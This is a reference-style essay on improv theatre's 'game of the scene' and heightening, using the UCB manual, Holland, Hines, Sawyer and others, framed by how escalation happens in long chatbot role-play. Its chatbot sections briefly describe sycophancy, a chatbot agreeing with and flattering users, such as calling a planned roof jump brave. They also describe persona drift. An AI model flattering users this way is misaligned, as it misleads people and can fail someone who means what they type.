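# Heightening the Game of a Scene and Escalation in Long Chatbot Role-Play

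## Improvised scenes and chatbot role-play: the basic terms

In improvised theatre, or improv, the performers make up the words, characters and events as they go. It comes in two broad kinds. Short-form improv consists of separate games whose rules everyone in the room knows beforehand, as on the television programme *Whose Line Is It Anyway?* In one such game, each line of dialogue has to begin with the next letter of the alphabet. Long-form improv strings scenes together into a performance that typically runs for twenty minutes to an hour, according to Uren (2008), in *Finding the Game in Improvised Theater*. The performers usually start from one suggestion from the audience, often a single word, and have to notice for themselves what is funny about a scene while they are playing it.

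Many improvisers look for the game of the scene, which is one unusual pattern of behaviour that the performers repeat and build on. Making the pattern stronger each time it returns is called heightening. Long conversations with chatbots can look similar from the outside. An odd idea turns up early, the user and the chatbot keep going back to it, and after a few hundred messages it has grown into something the opening messages didn't suggest.

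### Where the game came from

Modern improv grew out of theatre exercises that the teacher Viola Spolin devised. Her son Paul Sills and David Shepherd founded the Compass in 1950s Chicago, which American Theatre's *Longform Improv Goes the Distance* (2014) describes as the first improvisational theatre in America. Sills later co-founded the Second City, which used improvisation mainly to generate material for scripted shows. Del Close, who had acted with the Compass and directed at the Second City, wanted audiences to pay for the improvisation itself. In the 1960s he worked towards a long, uninterrupted improvised piece with the Committee, a San Francisco group whose members named it the Harold. He and Charna Halpern settled its structure in the 1980s at ImprovOlympic, a theatre in Chicago. The Harold has three rounds of three scenes, with group games in between, and characters and themes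 from the first round return in the later ones.

Close's students included Matt Besser, who formed the Upright Citizens Brigade with Ian Roberts, Matt Walsh and Amy Poehler. The group moved to New York in 1996 and later opened its own theatres and a school. In 2013 Besser, Roberts and Walsh published *The Upright Citizens Brigade Comedy Improvisation Manual*. Besser said in The Comic's Comic's *In Their Own Words* (2013) that the book took them seven years, partly because they kept running into things that happen in scenes but had no name.

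It is a little hard to say how much of the game is Close's idea. Birch (2022), in *The Mechanics of Spontaneous Comedy*, traces it to the pattern-making that the Upright Citizens Brigade learned in Chicago, which is a weaker claim than saying Close invented it. *Truth in Comedy*, the 1994 book by Close, Halpern and Kim Johnson, treats finding and playing patterns as a kind of game that runs through a whole performance. The Brigade's 2013 manual makes finding the game the performer's primary goal in each scene. Besser told the improv blog People and Chairs that Close cared about improv as an art form and tried everything, while the Brigade cares about comedy and wants every improvised scene to work as a written sketch would.

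### Base reality, the unusual thing and "yes, and"

A scene in the manual's style starts with a base reality, the ordinary who, where and what. *Get the Laughs, but Follow the Rules* (Zinoman, 2014) highlights one of the manual's recurring examples, a couple in bed after a one-night stand. The performers build up the base reality with "yes, and", which means that each accepts the information the other has given and adds some more. If one says the sun is coming up, the other might say she has to be at work in an hour, but she would not say it is midnight.

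"Yes, and" is the part of improv best known outside the theatre. Stanford's *Coming to Comedy Part Three* quotes the comedian Maya Rudolph calling it the "one hard and fast rule" of improvisation. Besser thinks teachers give it too much weight. He says it gets a scene started, but once something unusual happens, a different rule takes over, which he calls "if, then": if this unusual thing is true, what else is true? In the one-night-stand scene, one character remarks that it took a long time to get to a one-night stand. His partner might wonder whether he is afraid of commitment. If he is, perhaps he also balks at sharing a pot of coffee or saying when he will leave, and by then the scene has a game.

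The parts are easier to see in Monty Python's Dead Parrot sketch, which the manual uses as a model, because most people know it. The base reality is a customer making a complaint in a pet shop. The unusual thing is that the shopkeeper will not admit that the parrot he sold is dead. The game is that he answers each new proof with another excuse.

Birch reads this school's base reality as something performers set up in order to break. Besser describes it much more favorably. In *The Hidden Language of Long Form Improvisers*, a glossary Nat Towsen compiled from an interview with him, Besser compares it to the ground floor of a house, which supports the rest. Both descriptions fit the parrot sketch. The shopkeeper breaks one expectation, that people concede the obvious, and everything else about the shop stays the same. Without that ordinary setting, the audience couldn't tell how strange he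 is being.

Besser also distinguishes two ways of arriving at a game. In organic improv, the performers build the base reality line by line and wait for something unusual to come up. In premise improv, a performer walks out with an idea ready and uses one opening line to tell the partner who they are, where they are and what is odd about the situation. That leaves nothing to "yes, and", so they can start playing the game at once.

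### Other definitions, and teachers who would rather not look

Improvisers define "game" differently. Tim Paul, a Second City teacher whom Birch interviewed, thinks that improv consists entirely of patterns and that "game" is just another name for them. Katy Schutte, whom Birch also interviewed, finds games in an emotional dynamic, a topic of conversation or where people stand on the stage, and says that experienced players layer several at once. In *Game of the Scene*, Roe insists that the rules be about interaction, such as "when this person does this, I do that". His definition requires two people, whereas one peculiar shopkeeper could be enough for the Upright Citizens Brigade. For Uren, whose definition is wider still, anything that a performer notices can become a rule. If an actor stumbles over his introduction and says "I'm, uh … Steve", his character may be named "Uh … Steve" for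 the rest of the scene.

Another complaint is that looking for the game spoils the play. People and Chairs' *How I Lost Interest in Game of the Scene* (2012) describes a coach who drilled performers in finding a game and repeating it insistently. If a character both stuttered and drank, the coach thought it smarter to put him in situations that tempted him to drink than to build on the stutter. The writer saw the value of spotting patterns but found that searching for the right one interfered with listening. Dave Pasquesi, of the much-admired duo TJ & Dave, told the writer that he doesn't really think about game when he performs. Holland (2026), in *Is There A Better Way To Say “Game Of The Scene”?*, still teaches the game as a repeating comic pattern, but has started asking students what is fun in their scene instead of what the game is. Students who frowned at the technical question could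 talk at length about what was fun.

Mick Napier, who founded the Annoyance Theatre in Chicago, rejects all rules of improvisation as destructive. Roberts replies, in Zinoman's article, that nobody would teach driving or ballet without rules. Their disagreement is mostly about training, so one can agree with Napier about teaching and still find the manual's terms useful for describing a scene afterwards. The teacher Will Hines makes a point more relevant to chatbots. In *Intentionality Versus Flow*, he complains about performers who arrive with a complete sketch idea and won't adapt to surprises, then asks whether a scene can have a game with nobody steering. He thinks it can, if the players have absorbed the habit so thoroughly that they drift towards unusual things and heighten them without planning to.

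The Upright Citizens Brigade's definition is the most practical for comparing scenes with chat transcripts. It requires one identifiable unusual thing, so readers can check whether later moves repeat it. Under Uren's definition, nearly any conversation has a game, so the comparison would be true but uninformative.

### Agreeing with the performer

The agreement in "yes, and" is, by Besser's definition, agreement with the intent of the other improviser rather than the intent of the character that improviser is playing. His example in Towsen's glossary is a character who announces that he is going to jump off the roof of a building. The performer who says this wants someone to cry out and tell him not to jump, because that gives him a scene to play. A scene partner who objects to the jump is therefore agreeing with the performer, while one who took "yes, and" literally would accept the plan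 and add a detail to it.

Denial, the opposite of agreement, means rejecting what the other performer has set up. In an example from Hoopla Impro's *Agreement and Support*, one performer sights land in a pirate's voice, and his partner asks why he is pretending to be a pirate. The question may get a laugh, but it undoes the premise that they are on a ship. A flat "yes" is not much better, because it accepts the premise but adds nothing. Besser's partner on the roof avoids both problems by treating the roof and the danger as real and opposing the man who wants to jump, much as a real bystander would.

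All of this depends on two people who know that they are in a scene. Each can usually tell whether the other is acting or expressing a real wish by looking at their face or remembering earlier rehearsals.

### How a chatbot plays a part

A chatbot runs on a language model, a system that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. When a user sends a message, the software combines the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and the new message into one long text, called the context. The model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, and adds it to the end of the context. This process repeats with the longer text until the reply is complete.

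The model does not ordinarily learn anything permanent during a conversation, so all its information about the scene has to be in the context, which includes its own earlier replies. If the chatbot's fortieth message contained a wild claim, the model produces the forty-first from text that includes that claim, and nothing marks it as a joke or a mistake unless someone has written that it is one. The context also has a maximum length, so in a very long conversation the software may drop or condense the oldest messages, which often set the scene.

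A chatbot's persona is the character it presents. Developers train most chatbots to present a helpful and fairly even-tempered assistant by default, but a user can ask for a different persona. In a typical role-play, the user writes that the chatbot is the surly keeper of a harbour inn and that the user is a sailor who has lost his ship. The chatbot answers in the innkeeper's voice, perhaps also describing what he does, and the two take turns for ten messages or a thousand. The user's opening message resembles Besser's premise improv if it already contains the odd thing, and organic improv if it doesn't. Role-play can also start without such an opening, when a conversation begins with an ordinary question and gradually becomes a story without either side announcing it. The user may not think of it as a story at all.

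Persona drift is the gradual movement of a chatbot's behaviour away from its assigned or default persona during a conversation. Over fifty messages, the surly innkeeper may become courteous and end up offering the sailor a numbered list of options, as the default assistant would. The default assistant may also take on a manner that its developers never intended. Drift has no built-in direction, so it does not always amount to escalation, as when a persona merely fades.

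Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter the user. One common explanation is that developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of replies, and people often like being agreed with. Sycophancy is easy to mistake for "yes, and", and the policy researcher Helen Toner has compared chatbots to improvisers. The two differ in Besser's roof scene, where a sycophantic partner would tell the man that jumping is a brave and original idea. That would suit the character but let the performer down.

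A chatbot also has a problem that Besser's partner does not, because the user's own wishes and his character's lines reach it through the same typed words. The roof is an easy case in one respect, since trying to stop the man is the right reply whether he is playing or serious. It is harder to answer someone who writes that he has discovered something nobody else knows, because he may want an amazed partner if he is performing but needs someone to check the claim if he means it.

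Any long role-play that escalates raises two questions. The first is whether the escalation is heightening in the improvisers' sense, which requires a base reality, an unusual thing that stands out against it, and moves that repeat that thing more strongly each time. A conversation could also become extreme because the persona drifted or because the chatbot approved of everything it was offered, and in either case the transcript might show little or no game. The second question is what stops the escalation. In an improvised scene, a partner can react as a sensible person would, and colleagues at the side of the stage can end the scene. When one person is typing to a chatbot at home, it is much less clear who would do either.

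## The lawyer and the cat: how improvisers heighten a game

In *Easy Ways To Heighten Game*, Holland (2026) thinks a stronger move doesn't have to be a bigger one, though the common idea that heightening means getting louder, wilder or more extreme is partly right. Holland is headteacher of the Free Association, an improv theatre in London. His main example is a lawyer who wants to bring in a cat to help with a court case. The base reality is a lawyer's office with a case coming up, and the unusual thing is the lawyer's belief that a cat would be useful.

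Holland says performers can strengthen three things from there: the details of the game (which he calls "specifics"), the emotion of the character playing it, and the stakes. They can combine these, and if a scene seems to have stopped progressing on one, he suggests trying another.

### Details, emotion and stakes

Most people first think of heightening a game by changing the details. The lawyer asks to bring in his cat. Then he asks whether his dog could come too, because the dog is very intuitive. Next he brings his horse, for motivation, and finally a whole field of cows to help win the case. Each animal is harder to fit into a law office than the one before. By the time he brings the horse, the lawyer has also stopped asking permission, which Holland doesn't comment on but which makes the later moves stronger. The small reasons he gives matter too, because an intuitive dog has a job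 on the legal team and so continues the idea that the cat began.

The lawyer could also stick with the one cat. Holland suggests more and more complicated cat equipment, such as food bowls, toys and scratching posts.

To heighten the emotion, the lawyer can make the same request each time with more feeling. At first he would quite like to have his cat there. Then he admits that he feels lost without it. Then he begs for Mister Tiddles by name because he can't think straight without him, and he ends up sobbing on the floor that the cat is the only good thing in his life. Holland distinguishes this from a scene in which the emotion itself is the game. In that kind of scene, a character whose unusual trait is being a bit sad should be openly wailing by the end.

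A strong emotion heightens a game only if the scene has one. The improv teacher Jimmy Carrane recommends heightened emotion because it makes dialogue easier to find, and he gives the example of a character who explodes with anger on learning that a partner has been cheating. That may well make a good scene, but most people would be angry at such news, so the anger alone gives the performers nothing unusual to repeat.

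Holland uses "stakes" to mean how much the game matters to the world of the scene. Suppose the lawyer's routine case turns out to be a murder case. The accused is a famous gangster whom people have been trying to bring down for years, and only this lawyer can take the case. Even if he asks for his cat as calmly as he did at the start, the request is stranger because so much more now depends on him doing his job properly. Holland warns against assuming that higher stakes need a grander setting. The performers could move to the courtroom, but they can also stay in the office and make the case more serious.

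Not everyone would put stakes on the list. Hines describes the Upright Citizens Brigade's approach as playing the unusual thing rather than plot or stakes. In his example, a character asks for a divorce because it has been "a real C+ marriage". He says the performers should concentrate on the habit of grading feelings and worry less about whether the marriage ends. The description of his workshop *Play the Pattern* (2025) recommends repeating the pattern, repeating it with more emotion and repeating it with specifics, partly to avoid getting lost in plot, but doesn't mention stakes.

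Holland and Hines probably agree more than they seem to. Holland raises the stakes around the cat, using the gangster to make the cat a worse idea. If the performers forgot about the cat and focused on whether the gangster goes to prison, they would be playing the kind of plot that Hines warns against. So raising the stakes heightens a game only while the performers are still playing it.

### When the smaller move is the stronger one

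Holland's other example is a shop cashier who is too cautious about checking customers' ages. He asks for identification from one customer for a non-alcoholic drink, from the next for a car magazine, and then for chewing gum.

The scene gets sillier as the purchases get more trivial, so heightening doesn't always mean going bigger. If the customers bought a weapon or a car instead, the unusual thing would disappear, because a cashier who checks the age of someone buying a weapon is behaving sensibly.

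In his rules of thumb for performers, the improviser Dan Goldstein (1996) uses a similar pattern from the film *This Is Spinal Tap*. A rock guitarist shows an interviewer a guitar he has never played and tells him not to touch it. When the interviewer says he was only pointing, the guitarist tells him not to point. The interviewer then asks whether he can look at it, and the guitarist says no. A ban on looking is much odder than a ban on touching because looking does less to a guitar.

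Goldstein says that a game should rhyme. To rhyme with "star", a poet identifies the family of sounds it belongs to and picks another member. The guitarist does something similar by forbidding three different ways of paying attention to a guitar. If he had said "don't touch it" three times, he would have repeated himself without rhyming. Hines's workshop description, however, treats plain repetition as a simple way to heighten.

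*UCB Game Workshop*, an unsigned handout on the Brigade's method, describes each heightened move as going further from what people would expect in the base reality. This meaning of "stronger" covers all of these scenes, including the cashier's and the guitarist's. A horse is further from ordinary office life than a dog, and a check on chewing gum is further from ordinary shop practice than a check on a magazine. The thing involved can get larger or smaller as the game heightens.

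### "If this is true, what else is true?"

Performers use Besser's "if, then" question to find the next move. They take the unusual thing as a fact, leave the rest of the world as it was, and work out what would follow. Responding realistically to fantastic situations, as Goldstein advises, makes the question answerable, because if anything could happen in the scene, the unusual thing would have no particular consequences.

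His worked example begins with an accident. One performer mimes phoning someone called Maureen, but the performer who answers says it is a wrong number and hangs up. The caller remarks that he keeps dialling wrong numbers these days. The others ask what else would be true of a man who can only dial wrong numbers. Someone starts a fire and tells him to ring 911, but another performer answers as 411, directory enquiries. He tries to phone his girlfriend and reaches a woman who recognises him from his earlier mistakes and begins to flirt with him. The girlfriend gets suspicious, looks up every woman whose number differs from hers by one, and rings their doorbells.

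The answers here are of two kinds. The emergency call is another instance of the man's problem, in a worse situation. The girlfriend's investigation is a consequence of his problem, though she has no trouble using a phone herself. Both keep the game going because neither would make sense if the man could use a telephone. The lawyer's dog and horse are further instances. A consequence in that scene might be an opposing lawyer who arrives with an allergy certificate.

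The question also rules out most of what a performer might say next. *The Upright Citizens Brigade Comedy Improvisation Manual* treats this as a benefit, because a game limits the performers' options so they don't have to keep searching for new funny things.

Heightening a game rules out adding a random new absurdity. Suppose that after asking about the dog, the lawyer announces that he is a ghost. This doesn't heighten the game, even though being dead is much stranger than owning an intuitive dog, because nothing about wanting a cat's help in court suggests that the lawyer might be dead. The performers now have two unusual things, and whichever one they play next, they neglect the other. The workshop handout likewise tells performers to heighten the absurdity they already have, because adding unrelated ones makes a scene chaotic.

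The difference can be hard to tell from a single move. Brennan's *A quick guide to Game of the Scene* gives the example of two astronauts who have just landed on the moon. One of them, Christine, finds it anticlimactic and thinks the films were better. Then an alien walks in. The alien is a new absurdity in a fairly realistic scene, and if Christine had been amazed by it, the scene would have become about first contact. Instead she complains that the alien looks like it's made of rubber. Her reply makes the alien part of the game, as one more wonder that fails to impress her. When the alien offers the humans the secret of immortality, she turns it down.

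In a trickier case from the handout, a child's birthday cake is made of broccoli, and one player explains that the parents want the child to lose weight. In the next move, the child's present turns out to be a gym membership. The present fits the parents' reason, as does a parent's remark about how many calories ten jumps on the bouncy castle will burn. Without that reason, a reader who took the game to be "party food made from vegetables" would call the gym membership random. Finding a believable reason like this is part of what improvisers call exploring, and here the reason determines what the pattern is.

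### Who does the heightening

Holland thinks different roles suit different kinds of heightening. The character playing the game, such as the lawyer, can most easily change the details or care more about them. Supporting players find it easier to raise the stakes, because they play the rest of the world. For example, a colleague can come in and say that the client is a gangster.

He doesn't want performers to treat this as a division of labour, though. The cashier can't ask for identification unless somebody buys something, so the customers strengthen the game by bringing more and more mundane items to the till. The lawyer can raise the stakes himself by making clear how serious his case is.

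In a scene Shuback describes in *How to Organically grow an Improv Scene*, the players share the work almost evenly. A father obsessed with a wedding dress has six children making it. One by one, the children come up with reasons to leave, and the father finds a way to relate each reason to a wedding so that he can let the child go, until only one is left. The scene worked because it built up a step at a time, and Shuback thinks it would have fallen flat if the father had announced the whole mad arrangement in his first line.

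Performers can build on each other's moves even when their characters are enemies. In Goldstein's example of a sword fight, one character boasts that his sword has a certificate saying it is the sharpest in the land. His opponent is astonished that he doesn't import his swords. She accepts that his sword is the best in the country but implies that her foreign one is better. If she had said the certificate was false, she would have been denying his move instead of building on it.

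### Why a scene becomes harder to redirect

By the time the cows arrive, the lawyer's scene could hardly turn into a quiet drama about a bank loan. Keith Sawyer, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, transcribes improvised dialogues and studies how each line follows from the last. He has an explanation for this that applies to any improvised scene, with or without a game.

*Creativity and Emergence in Improvisational Theater and in Social Life* (Sawyer, 2026) begins with an empty stage and an actor sitting on a chair. If a second actor asks whether he would prefer still or sparkling water, they are in a restaurant, probably an expensive one, and the seated man is a customer with little choice about what to say next. If the seated man speaks first and shouts "Look out!", the other actor might be crossing a road, standing on a medieval battlefield or fighting in a boxing ring. A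 single line can therefore leave a partner a lot of freedom or almost none.

The lines add up to what Sawyer calls the dramatic frame, which is everything the performers have established about the scene, including who the characters are, how they are related, where they are, what has already happened and what kind of encounter it is. The frame includes the base reality and, once the performers have found one, the game. It changes in a repeating cycle. A performer does something that suggests a direction, and the others' responses determine how much of the suggestion becomes part of the frame. The new frame then limits what anyone can sensibly do next.

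No single performer controls how a scene turns out. If an actor announces that he is a ghost and everyone ignores it, the scene has no ghost. But once the others have taken up an idea for a few rounds, it is very hard to get rid of. In Sawyer's example, a couple who have established that they are celebrating an anniversary in a nice restaurant can't suddenly act as if they were in a car speeding to the hospital, because the scene would stop making sense. Even a tiny detail can constrain performers in this way. In another of Uren's examples, a small-town sheriff who swings one hip as he walks has to swing it every time he moves, or the character has fundamentally changed.

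Sawyer also makes a much larger claim, that the frame is real, has causal power over the actors, and cannot be fully explained by studying what each actor has in mind. This claim is contested in the philosophy of social science. The linguist Barbara Johnstone reviewed his earlier book on the subject, *Improvised Dialogues*, and thought it well worth reading but not quite equal to its ambitious theoretical goals (Johnstone 2004, *R. Keith Sawyer, Improvised dialogues*). We can accept that what performers have established narrows what they can coherently do next without settling whether Sawyer's larger claim is right.

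That book compares two theatre groups. Sawyer (2002) outlined the comparison in *Two examples of emergence*, posted to an academic mailing list before the book came out. Both groups improvised 60-minute plays with no script, characters or plot decided beforehand. Actors in one group had to stay in character throughout, while those in the other could step out of character at any moment to comment on the action and propose new ideas for it.

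The plays differed in a way that Sawyer says the actors did not intend. In his follow-up message, *Ricardo's questions about my improv example* (Sawyer, 2002), he reports that the group that could step out of character produced four plot lines and one developed relationship between characters, while the group that stayed in character produced two plot lines and eleven developed relationships. Sawyer attributes the difference to how each group could communicate. A plausible reading is that an actor who can step out of character can add a shipwreck by suggesting it, while an actor who has to do everything in character spends the hour talking to the other characters and so builds relationships with them.

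Sawyer also tracked when each piece of information entered the frame and how the actors' individual moves changed in response. He reports that the frame increasingly affected those moves as the performance went on and the frame became more elaborate. This result bears most directly on why scenes get harder to redirect.

The evidence is fairly thin. The counts come from one performance by each of two different ensembles, so the actors' habits or training might explain the contrast just as well as the rule about stepping out does. The counts also measure what the plays contained, not how tightly the frame constrained the actors. The growing constraint is easier to believe than the contrast between the groups, because Sawyer followed it within each performance and it fits what performers describe. It is harder to tell from two plays how fast the constraint grows or whether it grows in every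 kind of scene.

### A three-part test for heightening

Improvisers can usually tell whether a scene is heightening by listening to the audience. Someone reading a transcript needs a more explicit test. The one that this reference uses is its own, assembled from the ideas above, and no improv school teaches it in this form. An escalating exchange counts as heightening if it meets three conditions:

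1. The participants keep one pattern. A reader can state it in a sentence, and every new move is either another instance of it or a consequence of it.
2. Each move in the pattern is stronger than the last in its details, its emotion or its stakes, where "stronger" means further from what the base reality would lead people to expect.
3. Each party builds on the other's move, by accepting what it established and adding something that the other can use.

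The second condition applies only to moves that play the game, so the characters can stop to ask each other why without breaking the run. Under the third, a character can build on a move without approving of it. For example, a voice of reason who objects to the cat builds on the lawyer's move if the objection gives the lawyer something to answer.

The first condition is the easiest to cheat on, with a description as vague as "strange things keep happening". Sawyer takes a related problem from the philosopher George Herbert Mead. Once an improvised scene is over, every line seems to follow from the one before, although the performers could have gone somewhere else at each point. A reader who knows the ending can easily describe a pattern that leads there. It is safer to write the pattern down from the first few moves and then check whether the later ones fit.

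The lawyer's scene clearly meets the first two conditions. From the cat and the dog, a reader would write down something like "a lawyer thinks his animals can help him win a case". The horse and the cows both fit that pattern, and each animal is further from normal legal practice than the last. The third condition is harder to check because Holland's list gives only the lawyer's lines. If a colleague replies to the dog by revealing that the client is a gangster, and the lawyer answers that he had better fetch the horse, both of them are building. But the colleague might just say "great idea" to each animal. The lawyer would still get from the cat to the cows, with the same pattern and the same increases in strength, but by this test he would be escalating alone while his colleague approved.

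Some improvisers might find the third condition too strict, since a solo comedian or a sketch writer can heighten a game without a partner. It is included because in a conversation between two parties it matters who is pushing the game further, and the first two conditions can't show that.

Sawyer's restaurant scene fails the test, though he devised it to show how a frame grows and never presents it as a game. A couple celebrating their anniversary start to argue. Their waiter turns out to be a psychotherapist and pulls up a chair to advise them. The manager comes over to tell him off for sitting with customers, then recognises the wife, with whom he recently had an affair. The performers build on each other's moves, since the waiter responds to the argument and the manager responds to the waiter, and the stakes for the marriage rise. But the affair is a second surprise, and the scene moves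 on to it. A reader who had written down "a waiter gives his customers therapy" would find the affair neither another instance of this nor a consequence of it.

It can still be a good scene. It has a lot of plot, and by the end the actors are as constrained by what they have established as the lawyer and his colleague are. To heighten a game instead, they could go back to the waiter and ask what else would be true of a man who treats his customers as patients. He might refuse to bring the dessert menu until the couple have talked about their mothers. The manager might come over to complain and end up in the empty chair, explaining why he needs to be in charge.

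## The date who wants to wrestle the waiter: slowing a game from inside the scene

In *Calling Things Out*, Hines gives the example of a restaurant date where one person announces that he is going to wrestle the waiter when the waiter comes back. Hines lists ways a scene partner can respond to this strange move, and about half of them are bad.

Hines complains most about the partner who says, in a bored voice, that wrestling the waiter will be weird and the man shouldn't do it. The words are reasonable enough, but Hines thinks the performer is saying them only because a coach has taught them to point out odd behaviour. He calls this an acting problem. Less experienced improvisers tend to reject the idea altogether. They say they're leaving, walk halfway off and look to the coach for what to do next. Others say it's fine with them and they just want some pancakes. Some agree to join in but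 don't mean it, and nobody moves when the waiter comes back.

Hines used to tell performers in this position to ask why. He now thinks that only half works, because a bored partner can ask why wrestling would help and be no more involved than before. Instead, he advises performers to decide at once that their character knows this man, likes him and wants the date to go well, and then to say what they would say if all that were true.

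He gives four replies from a partner who cares. The first throws down a napkin and leaves because there has already been too much waiter wrestling. The second loves how mischievous the man is and is going to have pancakes. The third decides that the man is right and they should take over. The fourth asks the man to consider what wrestling the waiter would get him.

A bad reply and a good one both mention pancakes, so the difference can't be the words. A partner who only wants pancakes would be just as happy at another table. One who adores the man has shown how this couple lives, and he can build on that, perhaps by offering to wrestle the chef as an anniversary present. He can also build on the napkin, which establishes that he has done this before. The bored refusal only lets him answer "I will" or "I won't".

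The methods for slowing a game without leaving the story work badly when the performers don't care about the characters. But caring can also speed a scene up, as it does with the partner who wants to take over the restaurant.

### Finding out why

Exploring means asking why a character behaves as he does and giving a believable reason, without making the behaviour more extreme. Brennan draws it as the flat part of a staircase, using a diagram Hines showed him after a workshop. The performers go up by heightening, then move along the flat part while they make sense of what just happened, to give the next rise a solid base. Brennan says the scene will be very short if they only go up.

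In Brennan's moon-landing scene, Christine prefers the films because the real moon has no fanfare and no backing track. Her colleague Rick protests that this is real and the films are only films. Later he starts a speech about the brink of a new age, and she complains that such speeches are much less contrived in the movies. The performers could make another move without adding a second alien because they had established that Christine judges everything as cinema, so Rick's ordinary enthusiasm was enough.

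The *UCB Game Workshop* handout recommends justifying a character's behavior with a belief rather than a past event, which performers can't easily use again, and warns against explaining the absurdity away. Suppose the man at dinner says that this waiter stole his coat. The scene is more or less finished once he gets it back. If he believes instead that nobody should accept food from a person they couldn't beat in a fight, he can wrestle the sommelier next and his grandmother at the weekend. Wrestling a grandmother is a stronger move than wrestling a waiter, but an audience that has heard the belief will see how it follows from that.

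The Phoenix Remix's *Voicing Your Reason* (2017), a student's account of classes Hines taught in London, doesn't share the handout's preference. It lists a character's history as one place to look for a reason, along with philosophy and stakes. It also allows dumb reasons, which can be more fun to play than sensible ones. Either kind of reason makes the details easier to heighten later. For example, the man who has to be able to beat whoever feeds him might start asking about the waiter's weight and reach.

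A performer can supply the reason for odd behaviour instead of asking "why?". In *Assuming*, coreybrownanddirty thinks that performers often ask to avoid making a choice. The post borrows Kevin Hines's (not Will's) idea that the voice of reason is the keeper of all truths. Unless the characters are strangers, the voice of reason has seen the odd behaviour before and probably knows the reason for it. In one show, a performer playing a wife gave another man a peculiar look. The writer, also in the scene, could have asked what the look meant, but instead invented a reason by telling her not to try to adopt this one too, which established that she tried to adopt grown men.

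The line is funny and quicker than a question, but it hardly slows the scene. It turns a peculiar look into a history of adopting adults, so it heightens the behaviour while explaining it. Performers who want a pause would do better to ask a question.

They can also do without an explanation for a while. Uren describes rehearsal exercises that train performers to react to the last line immediately, without crafting a reply. In his example, one person hopes people will like a casserole, and the other says these parasites are eating for free, so who cares. The reply makes the second character's opinion of the guests clear without explaining it.

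### The voice of reason as brakes

The partner across the table who finds the wrestling plan strange is the voice of reason, or straight man. For *How to Be a Good Supporting Player in an Improv Scene*, Carrane (2016) asked six other teachers how to support a performer with a strong character. Hines told him that the straight man is the brakes. Braking keeps the scene under control, but braking too hard stops it. The straight man's job is to help everyone notice what is weird and let it continue.

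The workshop handout suggests simple ways to notice an odd line: a performer can exclaim, react with the confusion an ordinary person would feel, or repeat the line word for word. If the partner says "You're going to wrestle him?", the man knows which part of his line to build on. The reaction can also be silent. Jill Bernard, one of the teachers Carrane asked, has students play a scene in which only one of them talks, such as a parent speaking to a child who has come home late. She finds the silent player makes the scene more focused and believable.

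The Phoenix Remix reports from Hines's classes that the person playing the brakes should never talk the unusual person out of the behaviour. A performer can follow this rule and still be the brakes because the performer and the character want different things, as in Besser's rooftop scene. The character at the table may sincerely want to get through dinner without a fight, while the performer wants the man to come up with a good answer.

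In an exercise from the handout, one player accuses the other of something, and the other admits to doing it on purpose and gives a reason. The first player challenges the reason, and the second has to justify it again. After two objections, the behaviour is no more extreme than at the start, but the accused character has a much fuller philosophy. The objections have delayed the next big move and given the performers more to build it from.

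Some performers object when nothing strange has happened yet. In *Interrupting Instead Of Deciding*, Hines invents a father who is making dinner to give the children's mother a break. Before he can add much, one of the children tells him he is a terrible cook, though nothing in the scene suggested it. Hines complains that performers who do this create the weird thing they pretend to notice. The comment may sound like the voice of reason, but it makes the scene more frantic. Hines doubts that a scene played this way can last more than about 90 seconds.

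### Whether anyone should have the job

Students often complain to Hines that they couldn't think of what to say as the voice of reason. One piece of advice they get is to "react as you would in real life." Jen deHaan, who hosts the podcast *Your Improv Brain*, accepts that this is a good way to start but describes two problems with it. A performer's real reaction to something weird might be to freeze. And people from different cultures, or whose minds work differently, may not share a partner's idea of a normal response.

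DeHaan, an autistic improviser, found that working out what a typical person would say took up too much attention during a scene. It worked better to treat "normal" people as characters to play, who were unusual from deHaan's point of view. Later deHaan began to balance the scene instead, by asking what contrast it needed at that moment. A strange character can become the sensible one if the other suddenly does something stranger. DeHaan calls this position flipping and has used it with a character called Tog over about twenty hours of an improvised podcast. Tog is somewhat odd, but a visitor can still take him aback.

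Paul Vaillancourt, another of the teachers Carrane asked, doesn't think anyone should be only the straight person. He likes each performer to have their own game, because otherwise the scene loses half its possibilities. In March 2025 Hines went further and published a post called *Let's Ban The "Voice of Reason"*, though he had compared the straight man to brakes nine years earlier.

Holland (2026), in *Can We Treat “Voice-of-Reason” As A Verb, Rather Than A Noun?*, answers people who want to get rid of the voice of reason, though he doesn't name Hines. Holland likes the voice of reason, but thinks of it as a move that any performer can make and then stop making. He finds that students who think it is their role often end up just commenting on the scene.

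His example is a husband called Eric who can't believe that his pig isn't flying. His wife can tell him that pigs don't usually fly and reasonably ask why he expected this one to. But she can also have concerns of her own. Perhaps Eric wants the pig to escape from a farm she hates, so she helps him as revenge. Or she is worried about their marriage and thinks they should support each other's hobbies. Then she can tell him to give up on the pig and, in the same conversation, try to get him to come to her pottery class.

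Holland's version seems better. Banning the permanent role would do little harm, since nearly everyone here dislikes a performer who stands aside and comments. It would be harder to defend banning the move, because one of Hines's own good replies at the restaurant seems to be an example of it: a partner asks what wrestling the waiter would achieve.

If the move is left open to everyone, nobody might make it. Improvisers sometimes play two characters who are odd in the same way, like the two sullen goths at a birthday party in the workshop handout, and neither goth will find the other strange. DeHaan says the performers in such scenes can ground the world around the characters instead. At the party, a cheerful aunt with a tray of cupcakes would probably be enough to do that.

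### Going back to dinner

If the voice of reason keeps objecting and the man keeps insisting, after a minute or two they are having the same argument in slightly different words. Holland (2026), in *What To Do When Your Improv Scene Loses Momentum*, calls a scene like this "sticky". The characters won't yield, the situation hasn't changed since the start, and heightening the game through details, emotion or stakes doesn't seem to help.

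One remedy is to rest the game, which means returning to the base reality for a while before playing the next move. Holland finds the phrase hard to use on stage because it tells performers to stop something without telling them what to do instead. So he lists five things to do:

- Give in, apologise or shift position a little.
- Respond more honestly and specifically, particularly if the emotion has become loud and general.
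- Talk about something else in the characters' lives.
- Confess something that matters to your own character.
- Do something physical in the setting, such as cleaning or packing a box.

At the restaurant, the man could admit that he is being ridiculous and ask about the soup. His partner could spend a while buttering bread, or they could talk about a sister's wedding. The man still hasn't given up his plan to wrestle the waiter, and the audience knows that the waiter will be back. When the waiter returns, the man might only need to push up his sleeves to resume the game.

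A rest can therefore make a small move feel like a large one. If the man has been shouting about wrestling for three minutes, he needs to do something bigger than shout. After a quiet conversation about soup, the audience remembers that this is an ordinary dinner, and pushing up a sleeve seems strange again. Rough notes at the end of the workshop handout compare the game and the base reality to alternating parts of a song.

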